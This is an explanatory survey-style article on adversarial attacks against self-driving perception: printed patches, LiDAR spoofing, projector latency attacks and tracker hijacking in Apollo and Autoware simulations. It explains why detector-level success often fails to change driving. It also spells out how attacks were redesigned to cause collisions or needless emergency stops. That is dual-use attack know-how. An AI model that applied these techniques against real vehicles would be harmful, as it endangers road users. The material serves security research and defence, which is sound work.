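# Collisions and unnecessary emergency stops: how attacks on perception affect a whole self-driving system in industry simulators

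## From sensor data to braking, and how perception can be attacked

A self-driving car steers and brakes according to a description of its surroundings, which its software computes several times a second from cameras and other sensors. A perception attack is a deliberate change to the scene, or to a sensor signal, that makes this description wrong. A printed pattern on the back of a van can keep the software from detecting the van, and laser pulses aimed at a sensor can make the software detect a vehicle that isn't there. Researchers have published such attacks since about 2017. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", the security field's term for a survey), Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) reviewed 53 papers on the security of these cars' AI components and found that more than 86% of the work concerned perception.

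When perception describes the surroundings wrongly, the car may hit something, brake hard for no reason, or carry on as before. The outcome depends on the software between the sensor and the brakes, and three publicly available systems recur in the research. Apollo, from the Chinese technology company Baidu, is a full-stack driving system, meaning that it covers the whole chain from sensing to vehicle control. Autoware is an open-source framework that covers the same chain; its version 2.0, according to Autoware's *Architecture design*, adds AI planning alongside the older rule-based software. openpilot, from the company comma.ai, is an open-source driver assistance system for more than 275 ordinary car models. Shen and colleagues class it as Level 2, meaning that it controls both steering and speed while a human driver watches the road, ready to take over.

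### From the sensors to the brakes

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 40 km/h and another car is parked in its lane, 50 metres ahead. The cameras produce images. LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, produces a cloud of points, some of which lie on the parked car's rear end. Radar, if the vehicle has it, measures the distance and speed of objects that reflect its signal.

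An object detector, nearly always a neural network, turns one image or one point cloud into a list of boxes. For the parked car, it outputs a box, the label "car" and a confidence score. Detectors tend to propose many overlapping boxes for the same object, so a step called non-maximum suppression compares the boxes and discards the duplicates. The detector's output describes a single moment, and a single camera image doesn't directly show whether the car ahead is moving.

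Multi-object tracking matches each new box to a tracker, which is the software's record of one object across frames, and estimates the object's velocity from how its position changes. It typically opens a tracker only after several consistent detections and deletes one only after several misses, which filters out brief detection errors. After a few frames, the parked car has an identity number, a position and a velocity close to zero.

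Fusion combines data from different sensors, and the order of tracking and fusion varies between systems. Apollo first detects and tracks obstacles in the LiDAR data, then merges them with obstacles from camera and radar, as Apollo's *Lidar Perception* describes. The result is a set of three-dimensional tracks with estimated heading, velocity and class. In Autoware, the tracker itself merges the detections. It accepts up to twelve streams of detections and publishes its tracks ten times a second, according to Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*. Autoware's default configuration detects vehicles and pedestrians from LiDAR alone and uses cameras for traffic lights. A pattern that affects only camera images would therefore not affect object detection in that configuration, but it might determine what a car that relies on cameras detects.

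Prediction then estimates where each tracked object will go. The rest of the software uses the resulting list of objects. Autoware's *Perception* specifies these fields for each object: the probability that it exists, its class, shape, position, velocity and acceleration, and one or more predicted paths, each with a confidence value. The predicted path for the parked car should stay at the car's current position.

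Planning computes how the vehicle should respond. The planner outputs a trajectory, which is a sequence of positions with a speed and an acceleration at each. For the parked car, the trajectory will either go around it or slow to a stop behind it. According to Apollo's documentation for version 3.0, the planner takes its obstacles only from the prediction output. Autoware's *Planning* lists a second input besides the object list, the raw points that belong to obstacles, without shape or velocity, so a parked car that the detector has missed may still reach Autoware's planner as a clump of points.

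The controller converts the trajectory into commands. In Apollo these are throttle, brake and steering values, which an interface called CanBus passes to the vehicle hardware. In Autoware they are a steering angle and a target speed and acceleration. The controller follows the trajectory it receives, so if that trajectory includes a stop for a car that does not exist, the controller stops the vehicle.

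Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a separate layer alongside this chain. *Autonomous Emergency Braking (for Vulnerable Road Users)*, a page from the Latin American crash-test programme Latin NCAP, says that AEB in cars on sale monitors the road with radar, cameras or other optical sensors and brakes at up to 1 g if the driver does not respond to an imminent crash. Autoware's *Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB)* describes a module that checks for LiDAR points in the vehicle's expected path over the next 1.5 seconds and signals an emergency stop if the nearest point is too close. Because the module works from points, it can react to a parked car that has no bounding box and is not being tracked. In the current interface, described in Autoware's *Control*, the emergency-braking check also receives the object list. False points can also trigger unnecessary braking, and the module has height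 limits intended to avoid this "ghost brake".

Apollo 3.0 also has a safeguard called Guardian, which stops the car when a monitoring module reports that a software module or piece of hardware has failed. Its protection against attacks is limited because a detector that runs normally but returns a wrong box does not count as a failure.

### Four kinds of perception error

To change what the car does, an attacker has to alter something in this chain. The result is nearly always that the system misses an object, detects one that isn't there, puts one in the wrong place, or detects one late.

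The most familiar case is a missed object, where the sensors pick up a parked car, for example, but the detector returns no box for it. Attackers usually cause this physically by changing an object's surface with a printed patch, a poster or a camouflage pattern that disturbs the neural network but looks to a person like decoration or graffiti. Shen and colleagues found that half of the attacks in their survey altered surfaces in this way, on stop signs, vehicles, road surfaces and clothing.

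In LiDAR spoofing, the attacker fires laser pulses at the sensor so that it records points where there is nothing. If these points resemble the back of a vehicle, the detector may report one. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) worked through this example in *SoK*, a later survey of 121 papers, and were fairly sceptical about its simplest form. The equipment can place only a limited number of points within a narrow angle, newer LiDARs include countermeasures, and it is still difficult to produce a ghost object less than five metres away, close enough to trigger hard braking directly. They considered a moving ghost at medium range more feasible, provided the spoofing continues over many frames.

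An attack can displace an object, so that the software detects the parked car but places it a lane's width to one side. *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with a monitor, like those used for advertisements on vehicles or at the roadside, which showed an image that disrupts the detector for a few frames. The detector loses the true box and reports a false one nearby, and the tracker follows the false one. This technique, called tracker hijacking, appeals to attackers because the tracker can continue to drift after the detector has recovered. In tests with a real vehicle, the attack worked 79% of the time on average, but this figure measures only its effect on the perception software's output, not on braking.

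Late perception differs from the other failures because every bounding box may be correct. In *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) separate attacks on integrity, which make the output wrong, from attacks on availability, which make it slow or resource-intensive to produce. They point out that a car that perceives a pedestrian one second late may not have time to act. Research on availability attacks came later, and the survey by Shen and colleagues, which covered work up to 2021, found none.

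In *SlowPerception*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a projector to cast patterns onto surfaces in the scene, which made the software process a large number of phantom objects, and measured an average delay of 2.5 seconds. The delay is so long because the processing work grows faster than the number of objects. Non-maximum suppression compares boxes in pairs, so its work grows with the square of their number, though detectors usually cap how many boxes they pass on. Tracking has to match K detections against M existing trackers, and its work grows roughly as K·M², so doubling the number of trackers quadruples it. Phantom objects can also accumulate in the tracker's memory over successive frames without appearing in the final output.

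This also explains why *SlowTrack* (2023), an earlier attack on the same weakness, caused crashes more often than previous latency attacks. It slowed all of camera perception and caused crashes in around 95% of cases on average, compared with around 30% for the previous attacks, which had mostly targeted the detector.

A slow module does not always delay the car's response. Gu and colleagues stress that the outcome depends on how much spare time the system has, on any limits it places on the work, and on what it does when a result fails to arrive. Autoware's tracker, for example, publishes on a timer, and if one detector is late it extrapolates the existing tracks and publishes those. This works for a parked car that is already being tracked, but a pedestrian who has just stepped out from behind it has no track to extrapolate. The timer also helps less if the attack overloads the tracker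 itself, as Ma and colleagues tried to do with their projector. Autoware's own design notes treat low latency as desirable and predictable latency as essential, and such an attack makes latency unpredictable.

### What the attacker knows

An attack's success rate means little without information about what the attacker knew. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the target, including the network's architecture and weights, the sensor parameters, and the code. The attacker can use the weights to calculate which change to an image will disturb the detector most. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the inside of the system. They may develop an attack pattern on a different model and hope it also works on the target, or use a method that requires no knowledge of the model. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial access, typically to the detector's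 confidence scores but not its weights.

Of the attacks that Shen and colleagues surveyed, 66.7% were white-box, 24.1% gray-box and 9.3% black-box. Later work often mixes these categories. The projector attack assumes an attacker who has full knowledge of the detector but knows nothing about the tracker. *ControlLoc* also assumes full knowledge of the detector, but its attacker knows the tracker's rule for matching boxes to existing objects and can film the chosen stretch of road beforehand.

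The white-box assumption is easy for an attacker to meet with Apollo or Autoware, since anyone can download the software, but it is a strong assumption for a commercial robotaxi with a private model. White-box results are best read as an estimate of how bad an attack could be, which is more useful for building a defence than for judging how likely an attack on a particular car is.

### Stopping distance and time to collision

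Whether any of these errors matters depends on how much road is left. A car at speed v that starts braking after a delay t, and then slows at a constant rate a, stops within the distance

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

The term v·t is the distance the car travels before the brakes act, and v²/(2a) is the distance it travels while braking. With a delay of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², which is hard but well short of the 1 g (9.8 m/s²) that Latin NCAP gives as the upper end for AEB, the car needs about 15.8 metres to stop from 40 km/h and about 41.2 metres from 70 km/h. The second distance is more than two and a half times the first because the braking term grows with the square of the speed.

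For the parked car 50 metres ahead, the formula gives a fairly precise estimate of how long an error has to last to cause a crash. At 40 km/h the vehicle has about 34 metres, or three seconds, to spare. At 70 km/h it has less than nine metres, or under half a second. If the detector loses the parked car for one second, the slower vehicle can still stop in time, but the faster one crashes unless it steers around the car. With the 2.5-second delay from the projector experiments, the slower vehicle would stop about six metres short of the parked car.

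Autoware's emergency-braking module uses the same formula with two changes. It subtracts the stopping distance of the object ahead, which is zero for a parked car, and adds a fixed margin. With the default settings (a one-second response time, gentle braking at 3 m/s² and a two-metre margin), a car travelling at 15 km/h would be ordered to stop about nine metres from a parked car. That is roughly the speed the module's designers intended it for.

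Time to collision (TTC) is the gap divided by the closing speed, so the parked car is 4.5 seconds away at 40 km/h and 2.6 seconds away at 70 km/h. The closing speed depends on both vehicles. If the car ahead were driving at 30 km/h and the self-driving car at 40 km/h, the same 50-metre gap would give a TTC of 18 seconds. An attack that corrupts only the velocity in a tracker, leaving the position correct, can therefore make a harmless gap look like an emergency or hide a real one.

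### Two outcomes

To cause a crash when a car is parked in the self-driving vehicle's lane, an attacker has to make the car appear to leave it. In this move-out attack, the car's tracked position drifts towards the roadside, the planner treats the lane as clear, and the vehicle hits the car. If the car is parked at the kerb, the attacker can instead make it appear to enter the lane. This move-in attack is meant to cause an unnecessary emergency stop, in which the vehicle brakes hard although nothing in the real scene requires it.

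*ControlLoc* pursued both goals against Apollo in a simulator, as did *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), which concerns cars that share sensor data. In the latter's simulated drives, where the car's own actions changed what it perceived next, a move-in attack caused hard braking on a clear road and a move-out attack caused a collision. The other errors each tend to cause only one of these outcomes. Missing objects tend to cause collisions, and invented objects tend to cause unnecessary stops. Objects detected late also usually lead to collisions, unless a safeguard detects the delay and stops the car.

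## Why fooling a detector is not the same as fooling the car

Most published success rates for perception attacks, like the one for *ControlLoc*, describe only the output of the perception software. A printed pattern that hides a stop sign in 70% of camera frames does not necessarily make the car run the sign about 70% of the time. When researchers tested attacks with similar rates on complete driving software, the car often stopped at the line in every run.

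### What counts as success

An attack succeeds at the component level when it fools one module, judged by that module's output alone. For an object detector, the usual measure is the share of frames in which it misses the target. A system-level effect is a change in what the whole vehicle does, such as a collision, a needless stop or a traffic violation. Shen and colleagues say that measuring such an effect requires the full chain from sensing to control, running in a closed loop so that the car's actions change what it perceives next. Software engineers make a similar distinction. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) likens testing a driving network on its own to unit testing, in which programmers check one piece of a program in isolation.

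In some cases it is less obvious whether an attack has fooled the car or only the detector. Suppose a patch hides a stop sign only while the car is more than 40 metres away. The detector fails in all the distant frames, but a car at 35 mph (56 km/h) that brakes at 6 m/s² needs only about 20 metres to stop, so it brakes as it would have without the patch. If the patch hid the sign until the car was 22 metres away, the car might still stop at the line, but it would brake much harder than usual. This change in the car's behaviour is a system-level effect, but a test that counts only stop-line violations would miss it.

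Suppose an attack makes the detector miss a pedestrian in every other frame, a component-level success rate of 50%. A typical tracker opens a track after four detections in a row and deletes it after 40 misses in a row. If the pedestrian already has a track when the attack starts, there are never 40 misses in a row, so the car continues to treat the pedestrian as present. If the attack starts as soon as the pedestrian comes into view, there are never four detections in a row, so no track opens. The success rate is 50% in both cases, but the car might hit the pedestrian only in the second.

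Making a detector report a ghost car in the next lane is also a component-level success. The ghost car usually has no effect if the self-driving car is staying in its lane, but it may cause braking or block a lane change if the self-driving car was about to move over. To tell whether the attack changed the driving, researchers need to compare it with a benign run, which is the same scenario without the attack.

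### From missed frames to an unsafe car

The inference "the detector fails in most frames, so the car is unsafe" needs several further premises, and each of them can fail:

1. The test frames resemble what the car's camera will record. Researchers have often filmed while moving straight towards a stop sign, although a real sign stands beside the road.
2. The misses happen at distances that matter, between the point where the detector would normally pick up the object and the point where the car has to start braking.
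3. The misses continue long enough for the tracker to delete the object. If the detector missed an object in 90% of frames, independently each time, the chance of missing it in 40 given frames in a row would be only about 1.5%.
4. Nothing else supplies the missing object. A LiDAR, a map that contains the stop sign or a separate emergency-braking function might do so.
5. The planner would have acted differently had it known about the object, and the object stays missing until it is too late to react.

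Shen and colleagues describe two "semantic gaps" behind these difficulties. The system-to-AI gap is between what an attacker can do in the world and what reaches the model as input. An attacker may calculate the ideal value for every pixel, but then has to produce those values with a printed sign, seen by a moving camera in changing light. The AI-to-system gap is between the model's error and the vehicle's behaviour. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attack on camera detection alone could succeed in up to 98% of frames without affecting the tracker's output.

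A good overall detector score also doesn't guarantee that the car will drive safely, because the detector may make its few errors exactly where the car is about to drive.

### How rarely researchers tested the whole system

For several years, few studies tested whether attacks that fooled a component also affected the whole driving system. Shen and colleagues found system-level tests in only 16 of the 63 entries in their tables, or 25.4%. (They surveyed 53 papers, but some have several entries because they concern several components.) For camera object detection, the most heavily studied component, the figure was 7.4%. By contrast, every attack paper in drone security included a system-level test, as did 94% of those in speech and speaker recognition.

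Cost explains at least some of this. Shen and colleagues put the price of a self-driving research vehicle at about $250,000, and researchers also need a site for tests that may end in a crash. Simulators are much cheaper, but each group has to adapt one to its own attack, and results from different scenarios are hard to compare.

PASS (Platform for Autonomous driving Safety and Security) lets researchers plug in an attack or a defence, runs it in a shared set of driving scenarios, and reports component-level and system-level measures side by side. The driving software can be Apollo, Autoware or a simpler pipeline with swappable parts. Most of the testing takes place in SVL (also called LGSVL), an LG simulator that can run complete industrial driving software. Real vehicles mainly help to check and improve the simulation.

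Shen and colleagues tested three well-known attacks that hide stop signs, at speeds from 10 to 30 mph (16 to 48 km/h). The strongest, ShapeShifter, hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres. The car still stopped at the line in every run at 15 mph and above. At 10 mph, it drove through every time unless the software also received the stop sign's location from a detailed map. The other two attacks never caused a violation.

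The slowest speed was the dangerous one because the patch only had to hide the sign at close range, where it worked better. The tracker deleted a sign after 40 misses in a row, which took two seconds. At 10 mph, the car travels about nine metres in that time and needs about three metres to stop under the planner's normal braking, so misses over roughly the last 12 metres were enough. At 30 mph, the car starts braking about 26 metres before the line. To remove the sign from the tracker by then, the patch would have had to hide it without interruption from about 53 metres.

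Shen and colleagues also drove past a printed ShapeShifter sign 20 times on a real road and compared the detector's confidence with its confidence in the simulator. The average correlation was 0.75. This is decent support for the simulated camera images, at least for this attack at 10 mph, but the comparison doesn't test the simulated tracking or braking.

### The stop-sign attacks, tested again

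Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) examined the stop-sign attacks more closely in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* Several of them had also worked on PASS, so the two studies are not independent. For each of four detectors, they chose the most effective published attack (RP2, SIB or FTE). They printed full-size signs, filmed them from the road from 4 to 45 metres away, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance bands.

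They then ran the driving software in SVL, deleting the sign from the detector's output at the measured rates instead of rendering the patch. The pipeline after the detector was a standard tracker, a lane-following planner from Apollo, a speed controller of the type used in openpilot and a common steering controller. The car drove at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40, 48 and 56 km/h), typical speeds for American roads with stop signs. They ran each condition ten times.

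The attacks had an average component-level success rate of about 45%, but none made the car cross the stop line at any speed where it handled the unaltered sign correctly.

| Detector | Attack | Miss rate, attacked sign | Miss rate, unaltered sign | Stop-line violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | RP2 | 71.2% | 66.4% | 0% |
| YOLOv3 | SIB | 53.1% | 44.5% | 0% |
| YOLOv3 | FTE | 53.3% | 44.5% | 0% |
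| YOLOv5 | FTE | 41.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Faster R-CNN | SIB | 5.2% | 0% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues report each attack's overall success rate as the miss rate for attacked signs, averaged over the nine distance bands. They average the detection rates for unaltered signs in the same way. The highest success rate, 71.2% against YOLOv2, looks much less impressive beside that baseline, because YOLOv2 detects no stop signs beyond 20 metres, even unaltered ones, and all those misses count towards the attack's success rate. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. Against Faster R-CNN, the attack worked only between 40 and 45 metres, where missing the sign is harmless in practice.

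Even where a patch had an effect, it was at the wrong distance. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, YOLOv3 still detected the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker had a firm record of it before the car had to brake.

Wang and colleagues blamed two faults in the design of the earlier attacks. One was that the designers had optimised their patches equally for signs that appear large and small, although a sign appears small and distant for far more of a car's approach. A sign of real size L at distance D has an apparent size s = fL/D, where f is the camera's focal length. If the car approaches at constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has roughly size s is proportional to 1/s².

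The other fault was that the designers had chosen the range of sizes without considering the vehicle. Hiding the sign makes little difference once the car is closer to it than the minimum braking distance, and beyond the detector's range the sign would go undetected anyway. The distances in between, which Wang and colleagues call the system-critical range, depend on the car's speed and brakes as well as on the detector and tracker.

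The paper's redesign, SysAdv, corrected both faults and raised the violation rate from zero to about 70% on average, so the "around 70%" increase it reports is in percentage points. Correcting only the size distribution achieved about 20%, and correcting only the range about 28%. The overall component-level rate rose by only about a third, but within the system-critical range it more than doubled. In the clearest example, RP2 at 25 mph, correcting the size distribution alone raised the violation rate from 0% to 90%, although the overall component-level rate barely changed, from 71.2% to 74.2%.

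The finding that earlier attacks had no effect rests on only ten runs per condition, so zero violations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26% (at 95% confidence). The result also depends on how hard the car brakes. When Wang and colleagues reduced the braking from 6 to 3.4 m/s², the car committed violations in 20% to 50% of runs at 35 mph under the original FTE attack on YOLOv5, depending on the tracker. Some of those violations may have had little to do with the patch, because a car braking that gently has to start about 36 metres before the line, where YOLOv5 misses most unaltered signs too, and they list no runs without the attack for these settings.

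In the pedestrian tests, an older attack printed on a T-shirt led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs without any redesign, and the redesign raised this to about 82%. The zero result therefore applies to stop signs under particular settings, not to the attacks of the time in general. Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, and they left commercial cars to future work.

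### When precision and safety diverge

Two years earlier, in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2021) found a similar mismatch for a different kind of detector. They attacked DSGN and Stereo R-CNN, two networks that locate objects in three dimensions from a pair of cameras, and passed the detected objects to a motion planner. For each of 600 recorded street scenes, the planner had to find a path to a goal 15 metres ahead, in the same lane or the one to its left or right.

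One attack made tiny changes to every pixel. At its weakest setting, it cut DSGN's average precision, the standard score for detectors, from 70.9% to 22.0% on the easiest class of objects. Stronger versions brought it close to zero. The attack had little effect on the planner, though. At medium strength, the share of scenes with a safe path straight ahead stayed at 95.8%, and the collision rate for moving to the right rose from 1.7% to at most 3.8%.

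The other attack, a small patch, showed the reverse pattern for Stereo R-CNN. Its average precision fell only from 56.5% to 53.2%, but the share of scenes with a safe path straight ahead dropped from 95.3% to 80.1%. When Zhang, Lou and colleagues placed the patch in the part of the image the car was heading towards, the share fell to 54.7%.

The locations of the ghost objects explain this. Changing every pixel produced many ghosts, but nearly all of them were beside the road, where the car wasn't going to drive. The researchers suspected that the complicated textures there made false detections easier to produce. In their example scenes, the ghosts disappeared when they replaced the roadside texture with that of the road surface. The patch produced very few ghosts, but some of them were on the road. With a randomly placed patch, Stereo R-CNN's safe-driving rate was 74.4% if the patch lay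 in the car's intended direction and 90.1% if it lay elsewhere, compared with 88.1% without a patch.

Most of the drop in safety came from scenes in which the planner found no path. With the randomly placed patch, collisions on the straight-ahead task rose only from 1.1% to 1.4%, while the share of scenes in which the planner found a path fell from 96.4% to 81.2%. A real car without a path would presumably stop, so this failure is closer to an unnecessary stop than to a crash.

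Zhang, Lou and colleagues call precision and safety "decoupled", which seems a bit strong. The most intense pixel attack on Stereo R-CNN raised the collision rate for moving right from 3.3% to 11.3%, so large losses of precision did sometimes reduce safety. The test was also open-loop, and the planner worked from a single moment, with no tracker to discard a false object that lasted one frame. This probably made brief false detections look more harmful than they would be in a complete system.

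### What component tests are good for

Component tests are still useful because they are fast and their results are informative. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) put 16 LiDAR detectors into the same driving pipeline in CARLA, an open-source simulator, and had each drive 36 routes. Detectors with higher average precision had fewer collisions, with an absolute correlation of 0.90. Giving nearby objects more weight raised the correlation to 0.955. Computing the component-level scores took about four minutes, while driving the routes took three days per detector.

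These detectors made their errors without an attacker. Such errors are spread over many objects and distances, so a detector that makes more of them will tend to make more in dangerous places too. An attacker can concentrate errors in one place, or cause them all at 45 metres, where they matter little, so an average is much less informative. Weighting by distance helps with both ordinary and attacker-caused errors. Wang and colleagues began their redesign with component-level rates broken down by distance, so component tests can at least show where to look for problems.

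Another idea is to weight each error by its effect on the planner. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, developed a measure of this kind, and people sided with it 79% of the time in scenes where it disagreed with standard measures. Schreier and colleagues got weaker results from planner-based measures that compared planned paths with and without detection errors. The better one had a correlation of 0.77 with collisions, lower than that of plain average precision.

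For networks that steer directly from camera images, tests on recorded data have looked less reliable. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) describes two such networks that had similar average errors on recorded data, although one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) likewise reports that tests on recorded data missed many safety violations that appeared when the network was driving.

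### What changed afterwards

The stop-sign results involve an older detector, YOLOv2 from 2017, and patches designed against the detector alone. Later attacks such as *SlowTrack* and *ControlLoc* took the tracker into account from the start. Zhang and colleagues' 2025 survey starts from the difference between a successful attack on one component and harm to the whole system.

They also say that tracking can either filter an error or amplify it. In their scheme, an attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames counts as only moderately continuous, but a tracker can turn its intermittent errors into a lasting one. The tracker that protected the car from the stop-sign patches can therefore help the attacker, as it does in tracker hijacking. The scheme relies on expert judgement about each attack, so it is a better guide to which routes are possible than to how often they succeed.

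More recent work also includes closed-loop tests, although much of it concerns end-to-end driving models, which replace most of the modular chain with one network. *AD²* (2026) compares traffic violations and route completion under attack with those in a baseline drive without an attack. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) counts cars that stall separately from cars that collide or leave the road, so needless stops are no longer hidden in a general failure rate.

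Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, cite Wang and colleagues' result as a central reason for testing on physical hardware. They tested small model cars travelling at 1 to 2 m/s, with a network that turned each camera image into a steering target. The setup had no object tracker, so the experiment can't show whether tracking would have filtered out the errors.

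Closed-loop results can also be mixed. *ReasonBreak* (2026) tested attacks on driving models that reason in words. Successful attacks added roughly three or four collisions, depending on which input the attacker altered. But in some runs, the attack pushed an already unstable car off its original course, preventing one failure while causing another.

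## How a perception error passes through tracking, fusion and prediction

Tracking can protect the car, as in the stop-sign tests, or help the attacker, as in *ControlLoc*. Which of these happens depends largely on how many frames the software needs to open a tracker and how many it waits before deleting one.

### Tracking by detection

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, attacked detection and tracking together, and they describe the usual design, called tracking by detection. For a car parked in the lane, each new frame involves four steps:

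1. The software predicts where the parked car's box should be now. It uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating position and velocity from noisy measurements, which moves the last position forward by the velocity multiplied by the time between frames.
2. It compares the predicted box with the detector's new boxes. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a box has the right size but lies a fifth of its width to one side, the IoU is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. A procedure called the Hungarian algorithm finds the best overall pairing, and the software rejects pairs that overlap too little.
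3. If a new box matches the tracker, the filter corrects the tracker's position and velocity.
4. If a box matches no tracker, the software opens a new one only after H consecutive detections. If a tracker matches no box, the software deletes it after R missed frames.

In simplified form, the correction in step 3 is

new position = predicted position + α·e

new velocity = old velocity + β·e/Δt

where e is the distance between the detected and the predicted position, Δt is the time between frames, and α and β depend on how much noise the filter expects in the detections. Because the formula divides by Δt, a small shift has a large effect on velocity. At 30 frames per second, a box 10 pixels from its predicted position implies a velocity error of 300 pixels per second. With β = 0.2, the filter would add 60 pixels per second to its estimate after a single frame.

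For their main settings, Jia and colleagues followed earlier tracking research and set H to 0.2 times the frame rate and R to twice the frame rate. At 30 frames per second, the software therefore opens a tracker after 6 detections in a row (0.2 seconds) and deletes it after 60 misses in a row (2 seconds). The stop-sign tests used the same proportions at 20 frames per second, which gave thresholds of 4 and 40.

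### Why brief errors disappear

An attacker who only hides the parked car has to cause 60 misses in a row to remove it from the tracking output. If the attack succeeds in each frame with probability p, independently of the other frames, the chance that it succeeds in all of 60 given frames is p⁶⁰. This is about 30% for an attack that works 98% of the time and about 0.2% for one that works 90% of the time.

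Inventing an object is much easier than hiding one, because it takes only six detections in a row. If the false object has a 90% chance of being detected in each frame, the chance of detecting it in all of six given frames is 53%. This kind of filter therefore removes isolated misses far more thoroughly than isolated false boxes, which favours an attacker who wants an unnecessary stop over one who wants a collision.

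Later papers often repeat the claim by Jia and colleagues that an attack on detection alone needs a success rate of at least 98%. The figure comes from missing the car in 59 of 60 frames, or 98.3%. But the one remaining detection lets the tracker keep following the car, and with independent frames, a 98.3% success rate would produce 60 misses in a row only about 36% of the time. A 95% chance of 60 straight misses would require a success rate of 99.9% per frame.

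In practice, misses are correlated from one frame to the next. Two images taken a thirtieth of a second apart show the patch at nearly the same distance and angle and in the same light, so a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next, and misses come in long runs. Suppose a detector misses an object 90% of the time, in runs that average 90 frames, separated by runs of detections that average 10. The chance that it misses the object throughout a given stretch of 60 consecutive frames is then about 47%, compared with 0.2% if frames were independent and the average miss rate were the same.

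Long runs of missed detections may also explain why ShapeShifter defeated the tracker every time at 10 mph when the sign was not on the car's map.

The threshold also varies between systems. Jia and colleagues say that deployed systems tend to use smaller values of H and R, and they also tested R = 5 and H = 2. With R = 5, even independent misses at a 90% rate would delete the tracker 59% of the time. The 98% figure therefore applies to one configuration, not to tracking in general.

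### How the same memory prolongs an error

In tracker hijacking, the attacker keeps the parked car's tracker active but moves it away from the car. For one or more frames, the attack makes the detector miss the car's true box and report a similar box slightly to one side. The false box still overlaps the predicted one, so the software matches it to the car's tracker, and the filter estimates a sideways velocity from the shift. If the tracker has moved far enough by the time the detector recovers, the true box no longer matches it.

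Two errors remain after the attack stops. The displaced tracker can persist for up to R frames, and the real car has no tracker until the detector finds it in H consecutive frames.

For a move-in attack with the settings above, the displaced tracker lasts two seconds. At 40 km/h, a car that doesn't brake travels 22 metres in that time. If it brakes at 6 m/s² after half a second, it needs 15.8 metres to stop and will have slowed to under 8 km/h when the software deletes the tracker. An error of two or three frames can therefore cause a nearly complete emergency stop.

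A single brief move-out attack would cause a crash only if the safety margin were already very thin. After the detector recovers, the real car is missing from the output for only another 0.2 seconds. Including the three attacked frames, the gap lasts about 0.3 seconds, during which the vehicle travels 3.3 metres at 40 km/h or 5.8 metres at 70 km/h. With a car parked 50 metres ahead, the vehicle has almost nine metres to spare even at 70 km/h.

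The move-out attack becomes more dangerous if the attacker continues to hide the car after the hijack. The car's old tracker has drifted away, so the attacker no longer needs 60 misses in a row and only has to prevent six detections in a row. If the detector missed the car in half of the frames, independently each time, it would take an average of 126 frames, or 4.2 seconds, before six detections in a row opened a new tracker.

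How long the error lasts also depends on what the software does with an unmatched tracker. Jia and colleagues assume that the software keeps reporting the tracker's predicted position for R frames. *SlowTrack* describes a design that keeps unmatched trackers in memory but reports only active ones. With that design, the displaced car should disappear from the output soon after the attack ends. But a real car that the detector misses would disappear just as quickly, so the planner would lose its protection against brief misses.

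### How strong the evidence for hijacking is

Jia and colleagues sampled 100 clips from a public driving dataset and selected 20 that suited the attack, ten for move-in and ten for move-out. On average, the attack needed two to three consecutive frames to succeed. With three frames it succeeded nearly 100% of the time, whereas an attack that only hid the object succeeded at most about 25% of the time. A single frame was enough in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on the filter's noise setting.

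Move-in attacks generally needed fewer frames. As the car moves, a vehicle parked at the roadside already drifts outwards in the image, so an inward shift differs more from its previous motion. This makes the true box harder to match to the old tracker after the attack.

The test ran entirely on recorded video, without a planner or vehicle, and counted an attack as successful when the true box no longer matched any existing tracker. A more serious objection, raised by Ma and colleagues in their later work on *ControlLoc*, is that the evaluation specified the false boxes by hand instead of producing them through the detector. When they reproduced the patch method, it succeeded in 20.69% of digital tests and in no physical ones. The original result is therefore better evidence about how tracking software responds to a suitable false box than about whether an attacker can create one. The *ControlLoc*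 attack later did so with a real vehicle.

The weakness in tracking seems to be common. Ma and colleagues examined the 15 highest-ranked methods with public code on MOT17, a standard tracking benchmark, and found that 87% opened and deleted trackers in the same way.

In *Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers* (2022), Muller, Man and colleagues objected that the original attack exploits a flaw specific to simple velocity-based tracking. They studied Siamese trackers, which use a neural network to search each image for the region that resembles the target. These trackers don't depend on H and R in the same way, but projected patterns still hijacked them in 80.8% to 89% of real-world tests. Ma and colleagues reply that Siamese trackers follow one object at a time, whereas driving software has to follow many. The original design is therefore probably more relevant to Apollo and Autoware.

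An attacker may be able to disrupt prediction by changing an object's class without moving its bounding box. Apollo and Autoware also use class to match detections to trackers, according to Zhang and colleagues. When Zhang and colleagues switched a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second in a recorded scene, their tracking software discarded the car's tracker and opened a new one. The new tracker had too little history for the prediction software to use, so the system had no forecast of the car's movement even though the car was still in view.

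### How prediction extends the error

Prediction extends a track into the future, so a small error in velocity can become a large error in position. Suppose a car is parked three metres to the side of the self-driving car's path, and a hijacked tracker gives it a speed of 1.5 m/s towards the path. If the prediction software assumes this velocity stays constant, it will place the parked car in the path two seconds later, and the planner may brake now.

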